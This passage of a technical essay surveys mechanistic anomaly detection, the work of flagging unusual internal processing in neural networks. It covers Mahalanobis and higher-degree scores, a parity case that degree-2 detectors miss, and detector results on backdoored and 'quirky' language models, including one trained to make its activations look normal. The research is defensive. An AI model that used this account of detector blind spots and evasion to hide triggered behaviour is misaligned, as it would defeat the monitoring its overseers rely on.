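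This plan requires access from the beginning of training, but developers often fine-tune a model they have already trained. Without records of the original run, they would have to train a new model from scratch or try to explain the finished weights.

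## What the limits imply for anomaly detection

An analyst who can't explain a whole network might still notice when it handles an input in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrated this goal in 2022 with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In every training example where the diamond appears on camera, it really is in the vault. A thief could produce the same picture by tampering with the cameras, and the analyst wants an alarm in that case.

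Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, even when the input and output both seem ordinary. The analyst therefore needs a description of normal activations to compare with, but a low-degree description can leave out the feature that has changed.

### What counts as a mechanistic anomaly

Christiano and colleagues gave a definition in their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators. Let M be a network trained on inputs from a distribution D, and let L be its loss. Suppose the average loss is low and a set of arguments Π explains why, so that

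Ẽ( E_{x∼D}[L(x, M(x))] | Π ) is low

A new input x* is a mechanistic anomaly if M also has a low loss on x*, but for a different reason. The analyst flags x* when

L(x*, M(x*)) is low but Ẽ( L(x*, M(x*)) | Π ) is high

With no arguments, the estimator should treat M as a network with random weights and predict a high loss. For a classifier with ten classes, that might be 2.3, the loss from giving every class the same probability. Suppose Π lowers the estimated average loss to 0.2. If the estimate for x* is also about 0.2, the usual reasons for low loss also apply to x*. If the estimate for x* stays at 2.3 but the actual loss is 0.1, something outside Π produced the low loss. The paper's example is a financial assistant that usually scores well by making good decisions, but on one input scores well by laundering money in a way that the loss function misses.

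Podcaster Daniel Filan, interviewing Mark Xu, one of the researchers behind the idea, raised the simpler example of a model that checks the date and behaves well until day 50. Xu replied that if training covers only 40 days, the check always gives the same result, and any explanation of the good behavior has to include that fact. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies. The analyst can raise an alarm without knowing what the model will do next.

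Flagging every such change is reasonable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Something that never happened in a million trusted inputs should happen on only about one new input in a million. But false alarms are harder to avoid when conditions change. For example, a model trained before 2024 has never processed 2024 as the current date. In the vault example, if nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defense against a thief could set off the same alarm as camera tampering.

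### Scoring an input against a model of activations

No heuristic estimator can yet do this for a large trained network, so working detectors take a shortcut. They fit a model to the activations on trusted inputs and flag new inputs whose activations fit it poorly. The simplest model is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its usual score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

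Suppose two units each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The activations (1, 1) score 1.05, while (1, −1) scores 20. The second score is higher because the two units normally move together, even though neither activation is unusual on its own.

A pseudo-expectation doesn't assign a probability to a single input, but it does give the average square of every low-degree polynomial. An input is suspicious if some polynomial is much larger there than usual, which suggests the score

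score_d(x) = max q(x)² / Ẽ[q²], over all polynomials q of degree at most d/2

This score equals v(x)ᵀA⁻¹v(x), where v(x) lists the values of the monomials at x and A is their moment matrix. At degree 2 it equals 1 + D²(x), where D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the lowest-degree score in a family with one score for each degree of pseudo-expectation.

### The parity blind spot

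Consider three units that output +1 or −1. On normal inputs their product is always +1, and the four possible patterns are equally likely:

(+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1), (−1, −1, +1)

On anomalous inputs the product is always −1, and the other four patterns are equally likely. In both groups, each unit is +1 half the time and each pair of units shows all four combinations equally often, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. A degree-2 model of the normal inputs is therefore identical to one of the anomalous inputs. D² is 3 for all eight patterns, so it can't distinguish the two groups, however much data is used.

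Someone who already knew which patterns were anomalous could do better by flagging any pattern whose three units have a positive sum, which is true of three quarters of anomalous patterns and only one quarter of normal ones. But if the two groups swapped roles, the means and covariances would stay the same and this rule would usually be wrong. An analyst who has only those statistics therefore has no reason to prefer the rule to its opposite.

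One third-order moment separates the groups completely, because the average of x₁x₂x₃ is +1 for normal inputs and −1 for anomalous ones. The degree-4 score uses this moment. On normal inputs x₁x₂ always equals x₃, so the polynomial q = x₁x₂ − x₃ has an average square of

Ẽ[q²] = 2 − 2·Ẽ[x₁x₂x₃] = 0

On an anomalous input q² is 4, so the score is infinite and the detector flags the very first one.

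The same thing happens with k units whose product is fixed. As in the earlier ten-unit example, only the moment that involves all k units reveals the pattern. The required degree is k if k is even and k + 1 if it is odd. For a layer of 4,096 on/off units, the moment matrix soon becomes too large:

| Units in the product | Degree needed | Rows in the moment matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4,097 |
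| 3 or 4 | 4 | 8.4 million |
| 10 | 10 | about 10¹⁶ |

The analyst also needs at least as many trusted inputs as the matrix has rows. With fewer, some polynomials average to 0 by accident, and almost any new input gets an infinite score.

The analyst can get around the blind spot in two ways. If the readings are exact, Gaussian elimination can find a fixed product of any number of units, as with the parity equations discussed earlier. The analyst can also look at a later layer. Let s be the number of −1s among the three units, so that s is 0 or 2 on normal inputs and 1 or 3 on anomalous ones. In the two-ReLU parity network described earlier, the unit relu(s − 2) is always 0 on normal inputs but equals 1 on a quarter of anomalous ones. The network's output is 0 for every normal input and 1 for every anomalous one, so a model of the means is enough to detect the anomaly there. If a parity changes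 the network's output, it must become visible in individual units by the last layer. But a mechanistic anomaly may leave the output looking normal, so the analyst can't count on a later layer to reveal it.

### Sound samples and outliers

The discussion so far assumes that all the trusted inputs are normal, but in practice a small share ε of them might be bad. ARC suggested considering every explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the training set, and flagging a new input if any of these explanations fails to cover it. Suppose three mechanisms produce 90%, 9% and 1% of the behavior, and ε is 2%. The first two together account for 99%, which exceeds the required 98%, so the analyst flags any input that relies only on the third, even though it may be harmless.

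Robust statistics studies a related problem in which SoS has worked well. The task is to estimate a distribution's mean and covariance from a sample after an adversary has changed a fraction ε of the points. Kothari and Steurer (2017), in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*, search for a corrected sample that satisfies two conditions:

1. It agrees with the observed sample on all but a fraction ε of the points.
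2. Its moments are no larger than those of a well-behaved distribution.

For a single variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the second condition is

(E[(x − μ)ᵏ])^(1/k) ≤ √(Ck)·σ, for some constant C and even number k

This condition limits the harm outliers can do. To move the mean of a standard Gaussian by 1, an adversary who controls 1% of the points has to put them about 100 standard deviations away. The fourth moment about the new mean is then about 96 times the square of the variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so a suitable bound on the fourth moment rules out this shift.

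The general argument compares the corrected sample with the original clean one. Each agrees with the observed sample except on a fraction ε of the points, so they differ from each other on a fraction of at most δ = 2ε. Pair up their points as x and x′. Hölder's inequality gives

|μ − μ′| ≤ δ^(1−1/k) · (E|x − x′|ᵏ)^(1/k)

Both samples meet the moment bound, so after rearranging, the right side is at most a constant times √(Ck)·δ^(1−1/k)·σ. Any corrected sample that meets the two conditions therefore has nearly the right mean, even if it doesn't restore the points the adversary changed. If ε is 1% and we ignore constants, the error is about 0.1 standard deviations for k = 2, 0.03 for k = 4 and 0.02 for k = 8. Kothari and Steurer also show that no method can improve the error's dependence on ε and k under these assumptions.

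Searching all possible corrected samples would take too long, so the algorithm finds a pseudo-distribution over them and returns the pseudo-expectation of their mean. The argument above is a low-degree SoS proof, so its conclusion holds for every pseudo-distribution of high enough degree, even one that matches no real distribution. The original clean sample meets the conditions, so the relaxation always has a solution.

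With many variables, the moment bound must hold in every direction, and checking this is NP-hard in general. Kothari and Steurer therefore assumed that the bound has a low-degree SoS proof, and their program searches for the proof along with the corrected sample. Some researchers speculated that this assumption fails for certain subgaussian distributions (those whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant scale). *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) proved that it holds for all subgaussian distributions.

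Activations can have much heavier tails. The unit from an earlier section that is close to 0 on most inputs and very large on a few has variance 1 and a fourth moment of 103, so for k = 4, Ck must be at least 10. The guarantee for the covariance requires Ck·√ε to be well below 1, so it holds only if far fewer than 1% of the inputs are bad. The number of samples needed also grows as a power of the number of variables, and the exponent increases with k, so the method is impractical for a wide layer.

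The guarantee also concerns averages, which some mechanistic anomalies don't affect. If 1% of the trusted patterns in the three-unit example have product −1, every mean and covariance stays the same. A robust estimate of those moments is accurate but doesn't help the analyst find the anomalous inputs.

### Early detectors and whitening

The first detectors based on these ideas came from research on poisoned training data, where an attacker has added examples that teach a network to respond to a hidden trigger. In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced spectral signatures, a method that takes the activations for all training examples with a given label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the examples that lie farthest along it.

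The direction of greatest variance doesn't always separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned, and the poison shifts their activations by 10 along a direction whose natural variance is 1. The total variance along that direction is 5.75, so a method that picks the direction of greatest variance will miss it if another direction has a natural variance of 20. SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, first rescales the activations so that the natural variance is 1 in every direction. The poisoned direction, at 5.75, then has the greatest variance. The rescaling needs a robust estimate of the clean covariance, because using the covariance of the poisoned data would make the variance 1 in every direction and hide the poison.

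Both methods use only means and covariances, so neither could detect the three-unit anomaly.

### Quirky language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the broadest test of such detectors on language models. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another set, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, judging a text's sentiment and comparing city populations. The trusted inputs were easy questions with Alice-type names. The detectors had to pick out the Bob-type prompts among harder questions with new names.

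The results below are AUROC scores averaged over the tasks. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy, adapted from SPECTRE | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Distance to nearby trusted inputs (local outlier factor) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
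| Same, using the estimated effect of each attention head | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of sparse-autoencoder features never active on trusted inputs | not tested | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance after a normalizing flow | not tested | 0.737 |

The Mahalanobis detector, the quantum entropy detector, and a detector that compares the likelihoods of two Gaussians are all degree-2 models. The last scored 0.828 on Mistral. Quantum entropy has an advantage over most of the others because it uses the whole unlabeled test set at once. A normalizing flow is a trained transformation that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, so it can respond to higher moments.

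In principle, the local outlier factor can also detect a parity. With only three units, an anomalous pattern never matches a trusted one. But two random patterns of 4,096 on/off units differ in about 2,048 places, with a standard deviation of 32, so one extra difference is too small to notice. In the experiments, the local outlier factor's scores had a 0.97 correlation with those of the Mahalanobis distance.

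The averages hide large differences between tasks. On addition, the best detectors scored 1.000 for both models. On the population task, the average score over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, although Llama had learned the faulty rule. The best predictor of success was the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

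The detectors thus seem to work when an anomaly shifts the average activation. Their failures could be cases where only higher moments differ, like the parity example, or cases where the activations hardly differ. The normalizing flow and the sparse autoencoder did no better than the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, which gives the second explanation some support. However, both were trained on the original Llama model, before the fine-tuning.

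Analyzing the network's mechanism more closely didn't solve the problem either. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that detectors based on the estimated effects of internal components didn't consistently beat those that use only activations. After the Llama results, the group wrote in *mad research update 2* that models could develop practically important anomalous behavior that its methods wouldn't reliably detect. It then gave the work a lower priority.

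### Functional attribution

A newer method uses losses instead of activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how the loss on each trusted input changes. They do the same for a new input, measuring its loss against the network's original answer. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so a new input is suspicious if its loss has little correlation with those of the trusted inputs.

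The theory behind this is that a hidden mechanism must not interfere with normal performance, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space that have little effect on the network's behavior on normal inputs. Correlation is a second-order statistic, but here it compares losses across changes to the weights, so the parity argument, which concerns activations across inputs, doesn't directly apply.

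The researchers tested the method on language models that give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger is present. TED, which compares the neighbors of each input's activations, was the best of four baselines in all three of these settings:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
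| A trigger in a model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

TED's lead over the Mahalanobis distance in the last two rows suggests that the activations contained evidence the degree-2 model missed. This is the closest these experiments come to showing the blind spot in a trained network. It isn't conclusive, since the Mahalanobis distance with rescaled activations reached 0.853 in the last row.

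For image classifiers, the researchers used a rating that rises when a defense blocks attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores 1. Across seven attacks and four datasets, functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. These figures use the threshold that gives each detector its highest rating, which a real defender wouldn't know. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

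Functional attribution requires many more runs of the network than a Mahalanobis distance, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that uses less compute. It also requires trusted inputs that the network handles normally, but it still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of them contained the trigger.

### When a defender can win

These experiments test particular backdoors, but an attacker can adapt to a known detector. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study what a defender can guarantee. They describe a game:

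1. An attacker who knows the defender's strategy chooses a distribution of inputs D and a function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from D selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

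The defense requires the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it freely, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels m random inputs with the function it received and uses these labeled inputs to predict the correct answer for the suspicious input. The prediction is wrong with probability at most about V/m, and the sample includes an altered input with probability at most about mε. If V is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, a sample of 30,000 keeps both probabilities near 3%. Repeating the process with new samples and taking a majority vote makes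 errors much rarer.

This condition is hard to meet for neural networks, because their VC dimension is often at least comparable to the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one output in a billion.

A defender with limited computing power can still detect planted behaviors in any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some planted behaviors that such a defender can't detect, even with full access to the function and the triggering input.

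Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, ending at a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, its inputs are uniformly random bits, and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 60. At least one of them must therefore have a depth of 30 or more. A randomly chosen trigger has at most a 1,000/2³⁰ chance, about one in a million, of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree. The deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, so the defender can detect the trigger by checking how many questions that tree asked.

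Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses the way the tree computes its answer and doesn't run the tree on any other input. Similar defenses for logical formulas can miss a backdoor if they check one gate at a time. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that gives the wrong answer on only one input, the trigger, but each combination of values at each gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger doesn't look unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never true on random inputs.

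The game is an imperfect model of an AI system that learns to behave well only during training. There, the training process produces the bad behavior, so no attacker has to make a strategy work for a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues doubt that defenses based on further learning would help, since a similar learning process produced the problem. They think mechanistic defenses are more promising but have few examples of them.

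### A missing conjecture

The backdoor game is precisely defined because someone deliberately changes a function. For an ordinary trained network, the analyst would need an equally precise account of when two good outputs are produced for different reasons. In 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on using heuristic explanations to detect mechanistic anomalies. That work began with backdoors in networks where propagating covariances, a degree-2 method, accurately predicts how much the output varies.

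In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan. The center acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Work on it is mostly on hold while the center studies why models achieve a low loss.
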